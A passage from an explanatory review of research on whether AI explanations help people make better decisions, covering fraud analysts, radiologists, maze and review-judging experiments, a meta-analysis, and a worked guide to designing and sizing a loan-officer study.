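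The average times include an assumed 600 seconds for every escalated transaction, which the researchers added to represent the senior analyst's work. That added time accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save, because analysts escalated fewer transactions when they had the score. It accounts for only about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added, so most of that delay came from analysts taking longer themselves.

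The placebo explanations listed either randomly chosen features or useless details such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp. The analysts noticed that something was wrong, since they felt less confident and rated the available information much lower than with real explanations. Their decisions were still about as good as with real explanations. Real explanations made them more confident than the score alone did, without improving their decisions, so anyone judging only by confidence ratings would have favoured explanations.

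Neither study showed that explanations improved decisions beyond what the score achieved, so Amarasinghe and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call their conclusion drastically different from that of the first study. They describe the first study as finding that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The studies differ most clearly on the score itself, which reduced accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. The share of fraud cannot explain this alone, because by the first study's figures, accuracy at a 15% fraud rate would still be higher with the data alone than with the score. The second study changed several things at once, so the cause remains unknown.

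The second study also could not rule out a modest financial benefit. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated 90% confidence intervals for lost revenue of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. These intervals overlap so much that SHAP might save the retailer a percentage point or two of revenue, or cost it as much. Even one point would matter to a large retailer, so the evidence that explanations slowed analysts is stronger than the evidence that they made no financial difference.

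Martin and colleagues also trained simulated users to detect fraud in these transactions. Like the analysts, the simulated users did not do significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. This experiment extends the method from questions about a model to a real decision, but the agreement with the analysts is weak support for the method because both comparisons were inconclusive.

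The simulations did suggest a new design, a shorter screen that might save time. With TreeInterpreter, the simulated users did almost as well with just the score and six features as with the full transaction, losing 7.2% of revenue instead of 7.1%. However, nobody tested this design with the analysts, who said that many features matter about equally when a transaction is genuine.

### What three experts can show

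Professional analysts bring knowledge that crowd workers lack. They know what normal purchases look like and when to ask a senior colleague, and they could help the researchers estimate what mistakes cost. In interviews, they also suggested that the screen show how the highlighted features related to past decisions and direct them to the relevant data instead of adding another list to read.

However, their time is expensive. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who worked on the second study, describe the logistical problems of taking analysts away from their daily work. The second study used every analyst available for this job, so the researchers could not recruit more.

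Results from the retailer's own three analysts may be exactly what it needs, but they are much less informative about other analysts. Having the three review 500 transactions per condition instead of 200 measures their own work more precisely, but doesn't show how much analysts differ. If explanations help one analyst in three, about 30% of random groups of three would include nobody who benefits. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted their analysis of decision times for differences between their analysts, but this cannot show how someone outside the group would respond.

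With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign a separate group to each condition. Everyone started with the data only, then received the score, and then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. Practice could therefore explain some of the time the score seemed to save. It cannot easily explain why the analysts slowed down once they received explanations, though they may have needed time to get used to them. They may also have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

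### Larger studies with clinicians

Medical researchers have recruited many more experts by using short online cases. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a brief description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and measured how many diagnoses were correct.

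| GPT-4's output | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with brief reasons | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
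| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did significantly better, by 7.2 points, than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. This result is more favourable than that of either fraud study. It also counts against judging explanations by length, because the most useful output was three times as long as the shortest, while another output of similar length helped little.

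Part of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it gave its reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's output was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they analyzed only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, but this left fewer cases and excluded some in which the AI's help had mattered most.

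The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. The reasoning may have helped in another way, such as by making them more willing to accept correct advice.

Other studies with clinicians have found smaller or less certain benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when it also pointed out the relevant features of the skin, giving equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles. They saw the same images both times, always with explanations second, so seeing the images again may have caused some of the gain. The review *Which explainable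 AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy at reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with an explanation added, but this last increase was not significant.

Even experts doing realistic work may not agree on the right answer. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals each marked brief disruptions of sleep in about twelve hours of recordings. When they worked without AI, their agreement with one another was only slightly better than chance. When they used the AI to check their finished work, explanations improved their median performance by about 30% compared with AI help without explanations, but took more time. The researchers measured performance against the labels used to train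 the AI, so people could improve their scores by agreeing with it more.

Researchers can also judge users' decisions against ratings from an expert panel. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues had five specialists rate every possible treatment before 228 critical-care physicians chose among them. The study compared forms of advice, not explanations, but it shows that researchers can recruit hundreds of experts for a short task (half the physicians finished within 18 minutes). Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, although following the AI every time would have given only 31.8%. Measuring only how often they agreed with the AI would not have shown this benefit, because many improved on poor advice by choosing a treatment close to the recommended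 one.

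## Decisions made with AI advice: how much an explanation adds

Comparing people who see an AI's answer and an explanation with people who work alone measures the combined benefit of the answer and the explanation. Most of that benefit may come from the answer. The fraud studies suggest this, since adding explanations to the score did not clearly improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes how to measure what an explanation adds and the most it could add.

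### The best achievable score

Guo and colleagues begin by defining the decision problem. For a loan officer, it might look like this:

- **State:** the fact that matters but that the officer doesn't know yet, here whether the applicant will repay.
- **Signals:** what the officer can see, which is the application, the model's recommendation and perhaps an explanation.
- **Actions:** approve or refuse.
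- **Utility:** the value of each action in each state. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 if it approves someone who repays, loses $5,000 if it approves someone who doesn't, and gets nothing if it refuses.

The calculation also needs data on how often each state occurs with each signal. Suppose 80% of applicants repay. An officer who knew only this should refuse everyone, because approving everyone would lose an average of $200 per applicant. Now suppose the officer can also see whether the applicant has missed a payment:

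| Applicant | Share of applicants | Share who repay | Average result of approving | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 75% | 92% | $520 gain | Approve |
| Missed payment | 25% | 44% | $2,360 loss | Refuse |

An ideal reasoner knows these percentages and always takes the best action, so they would earn 0.75 × $520 = $390 per applicant. In general,

best achievable score = average over all signals of (highest expected utility of any action, given the signal)

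Nobody who sees the same signals can make more than $390 on average. Refusing everyone makes $0, so the information in the applications is worth $390.

The behavioural value of an explanation is people's average score with it minus their average score without it, when they see the AI's answer in both cases. If officers earn $250 per applicant with the AI's answer alone and $280 when they also see an explanation, the explanation's behavioural value is $30. They are still $110 short of the best achievable score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the behavioural value is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it.

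Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the best achievable score before testing an explanation with people. If an ideal reasoner would gain little by looking at individual cases, an explanation has little to improve. Researchers can then collect people's decisions without explanations and estimate how much useful information those decisions do not reflect.

### Why an ideal reader learns nothing new

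Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's output cannot raise the best achievable score of someone who already has both. The same input and output always produce the same explanation, so seeing it can't change what an ideal reasoner believes about the case or which action is best. The output is redundant too if the reasoner sees everything the model saw. An explanation could add something new only if the model had used information that the reasoner did not have.

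Real readers can't extract everything from the input. A highlighted route through a maze adds no information to the drawing, but it saves a person the search. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reader who could benefit from an explanation. One understands the case only roughly, and may find it easier to connect the explanation with the outcome than to work from the raw facts. The other knows how likely each outcome is but doesn't reliably choose the best action, perhaps because of time pressure. An explanation can help this reader judge whether the AI is right, for instance by showing whether it relied on factors that make sense.

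Both readers need some knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know how income or missed payments relate to repayment can't judge an explanation that lists those factors. To help that person, the explanation would have to include direct information about the outcome, such as how likely the AI is to be right.

This result gives a mathematical reason to doubt any score computed from the explanation alone, including its size. If readers have all the model's inputs, the explanation can help only with what they would have failed to work out without it.

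### Hotel reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues used these measures to reanalyse two published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. One group saw two similar reviews as an explanation, another saw a heatmap that highlighted the words that mattered most to the model, and a third saw a placebo heatmap that highlighted words at random.

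In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including one from experts.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 | 7 to 13 |
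| | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| | Random heatmap | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | All include 0 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | One is entirely below 0 |

All three explanations clearly helped people detect deception, but the random heatmap helped almost as much as the real one. Fok and Weld (2023) offer a likely reason in *In Search of Verifiability*, where they list the hotel experiment among several in which the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that makes people trust such an AI more will improve their accuracy, even if it tells them nothing about the model. The real heatmap may have added something, but much of its 10-point gain could have come from greater trust.

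The difference between the two tasks fits the calculations. Without explanations, people's judgements of the hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the available information, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the sentiment task, the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, probably because most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a book.

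Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the lack of benefit in the sentiment task. This is plausible, but they did the calculation after the results were available, and for only two experiments. The estimates also depend on how they grouped similar reviews, which they had to do because every review is worded differently and treating each one as unique would make perfect accuracy look achievable.

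### An audit of language models

Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to a task from mechanistic interpretability. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments and the other without. An auditor saw a piece of text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation listed one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, with a short description of each.

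The auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions. Its accuracy did not change with one or two features. It rose by 2 percentage points with three features, 3 points with four and 4 points with five.

For an ideal reasoner, the first three features contained nearly all the useful information. The fourth and fifth still helped the simulated auditor, which suggests that repeating information can help a limited reader. The one-feature explanation would have scored best on size, but it had no benefit.

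No people took part, so these results do not show that people would benefit from the features. The instructions also described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst only when it received features, which could account for part of the gain over having none. This difference can't explain the improvement from one feature to five, because the instructions were the same in both cases.

### Placebo explanations and a shortcut

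In their Airbnb experiment, Dinu and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose the more accurate of two price models. The main control was a placebo explanation. The real explanations came from SHAP, the lasso or ridge regression, another way of fitting a linear model, which shrinks the weights but keeps them all. Some workers saw models trained on 19 numerical features, and others saw models trained on those plus eight more, mostly yes-or-no ones.

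| Bar chart shown | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Workers shown random bars should have been guessing, so 60.2% is surprisingly high. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they may have used a shortcut, always choosing the model with the lower error displayed on the screen. That would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27. The placebo results almost exactly match what this shortcut would give, although nobody tested whether people used it.

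With 27 features, SHAP improved accuracy by about 9 points compared with the placebo, while ridge regression reduced it by more than 13. Without the placebo group, a researcher might have compared SHAP with the 50% accuracy expected from guessing and concluded that it helped twice as much as it did. In the statistical analysis, ridge regression was the best option with the smaller set of features and the worst with the larger one, which counts against assuming that one kind of explanation is always easier to use.

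### Convincing explanations for wrong predictions

An explanation might also help people notice when an AI is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested this for image classifiers in 19 studies of 50 crowd workers each. It compared two methods that produce heatmaps, GradCAM and BagNet, with two that use prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The prototype methods justify a classification by matching parts of the photograph to patches of earlier photographs.

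In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

| Method and photographs | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Chose the right answer from four when the model was right |
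|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% |

On average, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the distinction task, random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. People did better than that when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, those who saw heatmaps chose the correct answer only 26% to 32% of the time.

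Kim and colleagues attribute the 60% to confirmation bias. However, the study had no group without explanations, because with the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The results show that people were poor at using these explanations to tell good predictions from bad ones, but without that comparison, they don't show that the explanations made people more trusting.

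ProtoTree also shows that cutting an explanation down to a small size may not make it easy to use. The full tree for birds has 511 questions, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers asked participants to answer only the last two on the path. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so most understood how such trees work. But answering a ProtoTree question requires judging whether part of a photograph resembles a prototype, and people's ratings of the resemblance had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's.

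Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that most explanations fail because they describe how the AI reached its answer instead of giving the user a way to check whether the answer is right. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a route, they can check whether it crosses a wall.

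They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. The comparison also shows a limit. If a highlighted route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another route may still exist.

In many common tasks, people can't use an explanation to check whether the AI's advice is right. For example, they can't tell whether a defendant will reoffend from a list of the factors that raised the defendant's risk score. An explanation that quotes a trusted source can let them confirm the answer to a factual question.

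As evidence, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments, including the apartment and fraud studies. For each, they asked whether people given an AI's advice and explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone, which they call complementary performance. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same effect. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

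Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by varying how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it.

In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI gave them answers that were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests, so participants could not improve just by copying it. When the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a route that passed through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

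- **Harder mazes.** A highlighted route did not reduce overreliance in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, but it did in mazes 50 squares wide, where it also improved accuracy. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too.
- **Harder explanations.** Other participants read the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They relied on wrong answers more than people who saw it highlighted, and about as much as people with no explanation.
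- **More obvious mistakes.** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance was 0%. This was an exploratory test with 15 people, each of whom saw only a few wrong answers.
- **Higher rewards.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

In the last study, people also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

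These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance. They also show a weakness in measuring an explanation by its number of steps, because a route has the same number whether it is highlighted or written out. But mistakes in the mazes were unusually easy to recognise, which is rarely true of mistakes in a loan recommendation or a medical diagnosis. An AI that could turn its route blue after crossing a wall would already have detected its own mistake.

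Guo and colleagues disagree that an explanation has to make an answer checkable. They point out that an explanation can also help by warning people that the AI is unreliable, so they rely more on their own knowledge. Part of the disagreement comes from different standards. Guo and colleagues count any improvement over showing people the AI's answer alone, so they would count the hotel-review heatmap as a success. Fok and Weld count it as a failure because people still did worse than the AI. A company that must keep a person in charge might care about the first standard, while one deciding whether to involve a person at all needs the second.

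### Explanations written by a language model

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use a language model's fluent explanations and the documents behind its answers. Each of 208 crowd workers saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, the workers could click to read two documents behind the verdict, then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

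One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict, another saw reasons for its uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and how certain the AI was.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 3.88 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 3.80 |
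| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 3.32 |

The explanations had no significant effect on whether people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. But people rated the explanations more helpful than the restatement, and opened fewer documents when they had an explanation. The explanations may have saved some reading without making decisions worse. Warren and colleagues designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small difference in overreliance.

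The researchers conclude that access to evidence helps people assess an AI critically. This fits the argument about checking, and participants opened documents much more often than people did in earlier studies that required following links. But all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much overreliance the evidence prevented.

A chat assistant could also answer questions about a model's explanations. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 42 people forecast bike rentals with a deliberately weakened model. Everyone saw charts explaining the model's forecasts. Some could ask a language model about the charts, while others had fixed written guidance. Both groups did better than the weakened model, with an average error of 99 bikes instead of 121, but the chat assistant gave no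 advantage over the written guidance. Everyone had also practised with feedback, so either the charts or the practice could have caused the improvement.

### The average effect across studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each measured how often people classified something correctly, for example by judging whether a review was genuine. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts did, because practice can affect the later results. Haag also excluded forward-simulation studies.

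The results are in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. If people's accuracy in a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is an improvement of 5 points.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Variation not due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
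| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

With that standard deviation, people given an AI's answer with an explanation would be about 5 points more accurate than people working alone, but only about 1 point more accurate than people given the answer without an explanation. The two figures come from partly different studies, so their difference is not an exact measure of how much the answer alone helps.

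Even the small effect of explanations is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

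The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that listed important features, gave similar examples or described what would change the answer, although many papers compare these types. Five unusual results accounted for much of the variation between studies. Without them, the average effect was 0.10 and only 15% of the variation was beyond what chance would produce.

Another meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in 2024, covered a wider range of decisions made with AI. Guo and colleagues report that about half of its studies included explanations and the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

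Haag measured the share of all decisions that were right, so the small average effect could hide a difference in how many of the AI's mistakes people caught. Overall accuracy hid such a difference in the food experiment.

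## How to run a study that tests whether explanations help people act correctly

Suppose a bank's model already recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and the bank is considering adding a list of the factors behind each recommendation. The bank can't learn from an average across 33 studies whether this list will help its own loan officers, so it has to test the list. It should make most of the important choices about the test before any officer sees the list.

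| Step | What the bank does | Error this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Name the user and the action | Specifies loan officers who approve or refuse applications | Testing a task that has little to do with the real decision |
| Define a correct action | Works out which decision is best given what the officer can see | Counting reasonable decisions as mistakes |
| Choose cases | Picks varied applications, including some that the AI gets wrong | Missing overreliance, or relying on a few odd cases |
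| Set the conditions | Compares four versions of the officers' screen | Crediting the explanation with the benefit of the advice |
| Choose participants | Recruits its officers, or people with similar knowledge | Applying results to people who would behave differently |
| Fix the sample size | Calculates how many people it needs to detect a worthwhile improvement | Mistaking a study that was too small for proof of no effect |
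| Preregister | Records the main measure, exclusions and analysis | Choosing the most flattering result afterwards |
| Pilot | Tries the study on a few people and asks what they understood | Collecting data with confusing instructions or a task that is too easy |
| Run | Assigns people to conditions at random and logs what they do | Comparing groups that differed from the start |
| Analyse | Follows the plan, with separate results for the AI's mistakes | Hiding missed errors behind a higher average |

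### What counts as a correct decision

In the earlier loan example, the bank earns $1,000 from a borrower who repays and loses $5,000 on one who doesn't. If an applicant has a probability p of repaying, approving the loan is worth

1,000p − 5,000(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying will probably repay, but the officer should still refuse. If the researchers only ask participants to "make the right decision", some will approve everyone who is more likely than not to repay. The study would count approvals like this one as mistakes, although the participants were solving a different problem.

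*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call decisions flawed only if a perfect reasoner could have found the best decisions from the information participants received. Participants need to know the possible actions and outcomes, how the researchers will score them, and enough about how the evidence relates to the outcomes. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions the paper examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information.

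They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see an AI's delay prediction and its confidence figure, but they don't know how often flights are late or exactly what the figure means. If people follow wrong advice more often when they also see explanations, the researchers can't conclude that the explanations made them rely on the AI too much, because participants couldn't have worked out how much to rely on it.

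A good decision can also turn out badly. Approving a loan to a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying is correct even if the borrower later defaults. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend judging decisions against the best one available at the time, and paying participants by the same rule. Real outcomes can still help compare two screens over many cases, because bad luck should affect both about equally. But the bank knows the outcome only for people it lent to, so a test based on past loans leaves out everyone it refused.

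Specialists can supply the correct answers when nobody has recorded an outcome. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge, with advice from GPT-5.1, whether used cars were reasonably priced. Three independent car experts decided the correct answers without seeing the AI's advice, so it could not influence their answers.

### Four versions of the screen

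The bank should randomly assign each officer to one of four conditions. These results are invented:

| What the officer has | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 72% |
| The application and the AI's recommendation | 82% |
| The same, with an explanation | 83% |
| The same, with a placebo explanation | 83% |

Only the second group reveals that 10 of the 11 points between working alone and having the full explanation come from the AI's answers. The placebo group shows that the last point may have nothing to do with the explanation's content. Placebo explanations can change behaviour on their own. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people agreed with an AI much more often when given placebo explanations than when given none.

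Comparing the other groups with the officers working alone shows whether the AI helps at all. Mishra and colleagues had no such group and no placebo. All four of their groups had AI advice and were right on 61.8% to 66.9% of the cars. Copying the AI every time would have given 75%, but the experiment doesn't show how well the participants would have done without the AI.

A placebo should look like the real explanation and take about as long to read. One option is to show the explanation for a different case, as Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models as the judges. In a loan study, the bank would have to check that the substituted explanation didn't contradict the application. An officer who reads that a high income counted in the applicant's favour, and then sees a low income on the form, will know that something is wrong, and the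 study would then test how people react to an obvious error.

Some studies need fewer than four groups. If the bank will use the AI anyway and only wants to know whether to switch the explanations on, it can compare a group that sees only the recommendation with a group that also sees the explanation. It also needs the placebo group if it wants to claim that the content of the explanations helps.

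### Why the AI's mistakes need separate results

Suppose the AI is right on 80% of cases. With the recommendation alone, officers accept 95% of its right answers and reject 30% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 97% and reject 27%. There are only two possible decisions, so rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. Accuracy is then

share of cases the AI gets right × right answers accepted + share it gets wrong × wrong answers rejected

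- **Recommendation alone:** 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 82%
- **With an explanation:** 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.27 = 0.776 + 0.054 = 83%

Accuracy rises although officers catch fewer of the AI's errors. For every 1,000 applications, the numbers are:

| | Recommendation alone | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 760 | 776 |
| Rejected a right answer | 40 | 24 |
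| Rejected a wrong answer | 60 | 54 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 140 | 146 |
| Correct decisions | 820 | 830 |

When an AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, a change in how people treat its right answers affects accuracy four times as much as an equal change in how they treat its wrong ones. The gain of 2 percentage points on right answers would therefore have outweighed any loss of less than 8 points on wrong ones.

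The explanation could also lose the bank money. Suppose the AI had recommended approving all 1,000 applicants. The 16 extra good loans would earn $16,000, but the 6 extra bad ones would lose $30,000. The bank would be $14,000 worse off, even though its officers were more accurate.

With another explanation, officers might still accept 95% of right answers but reject 35% of wrong ones, up from before. Accuracy would again be 83%, but this time because officers caught more errors. Schoeffer et al. show in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two changes can improve accuracy equally while one makes people follow the AI more and the other less. Accuracy can also stay the same while people's behaviour changes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions,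 although people seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when the AI also predicted what would happen.

The used-car experiment produced results much like the worked example. Mishra and colleagues tested written explanations and, separately, a display that showed what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the technical details:

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
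|---|---|---|
| Without written explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With written explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Both additions significantly increased how often people accepted right advice. The separate verdicts also significantly reduced how often they rejected wrong advice, while the small drop with written explanations could easily be due to chance. The written explanations improved accuracy by about 3 points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

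A researcher can learn more by recording people's own answers before showing them the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes one rate for how often people rely on the AI when only the AI was right, and another for how often they rely on themselves when only they were right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only the important features, but were worse at keeping their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. In the food experiment, by contrast, examples helped people catch the AI's mistakes, so a bank shouldn't assume that either result will apply to loans.

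The drawback of asking for a first answer is that people have to commit themselves before they see the advice, which they might not do at work. The bank should ask for one only if it would also do so in the finished system, or if it also tests a version without the question.

### Choosing the cases

Mishra and colleagues built a pool of 64 cars. They balanced it between reasonable and excessive prices, and between cars on which the AI's two partial verdicts agreed and cars on which they conflicted. In each of the four combinations, they chose three cars the AI had judged correctly for every one it had judged wrongly. Agreement therefore carried no information about whether the AI was right, so participants were mistaken to follow the advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed.

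The cases should also vary in difficulty. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no reduction in overreliance because they covered a narrow range of tasks, in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. If the bank tests only easy applications, it could miss a benefit that appears on difficult ones.

A sample with the AI's normal error rate may contain too few mistakes to study. The bank can include extra mistakes and then give them less weight when it estimates overall accuracy. But officers who notice more mistakes than usual may start to trust the AI less, and reweighting can't correct for that. The fraud studies had a similar problem with the share of fraudulent payments.

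### How many people to recruit

Suppose the bank would add explanations if they raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. The usual formula gives

judgements per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 818

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The products 0.82 × 0.18 and 0.87 × 0.13 measure how much right-or-wrong answers vary at 82% and 87% accuracy.

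These 818 judgements have to be independent, but 20 judgements by one officer are not. A careful officer will tend to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.05, the bank has to multiply by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each condition therefore needs 818 × 1.95 ≈ 1,595 judgements, or about 80 people, which makes 320 people for all four conditions. Treating the judgements as independent would have given 41 people per condition, which is far too few.

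The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the plan | People per condition |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 196 |
| 40 cases per person instead of 20 | 60 |
| Improvement from 82% to 83% instead of 87% | About 2,200 |

Doubling the number of cases per person reduces the number of people needed by only 20 per condition. Even with unlimited cases per person, the bank would need at least 41 people, because it can't learn how much people differ from one another by giving each person more cases.

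The study would also be too small to detect the drop in caught errors from the worked example. Each person sees about four cases that the AI gets wrong, so 80 people would judge about 320 such cases. That is enough to detect a fall in the share of errors caught from 30% to about 20%, but detecting a fall to 27% would take about 1,000 people per condition. A bank that cares most about missed errors should choose its sample size to detect changes in them. Otherwise, it should at least report how large a drop the study could have missed.

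Accuracy can vary between cases as well as between people. In the used-car experiment, it varied a great deal from car to car but hardly at all between participants once the analysis allowed for the cars. Mishra and colleagues gave each participant 16 cars from the pool of 64 and used a statistical model that allowed for differences between both people and cars. Still, the AI had misjudged only 16 of the 64 cars, so the results for wrong advice could depend on a few unusual ones.

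### Setting the rules and trying them out

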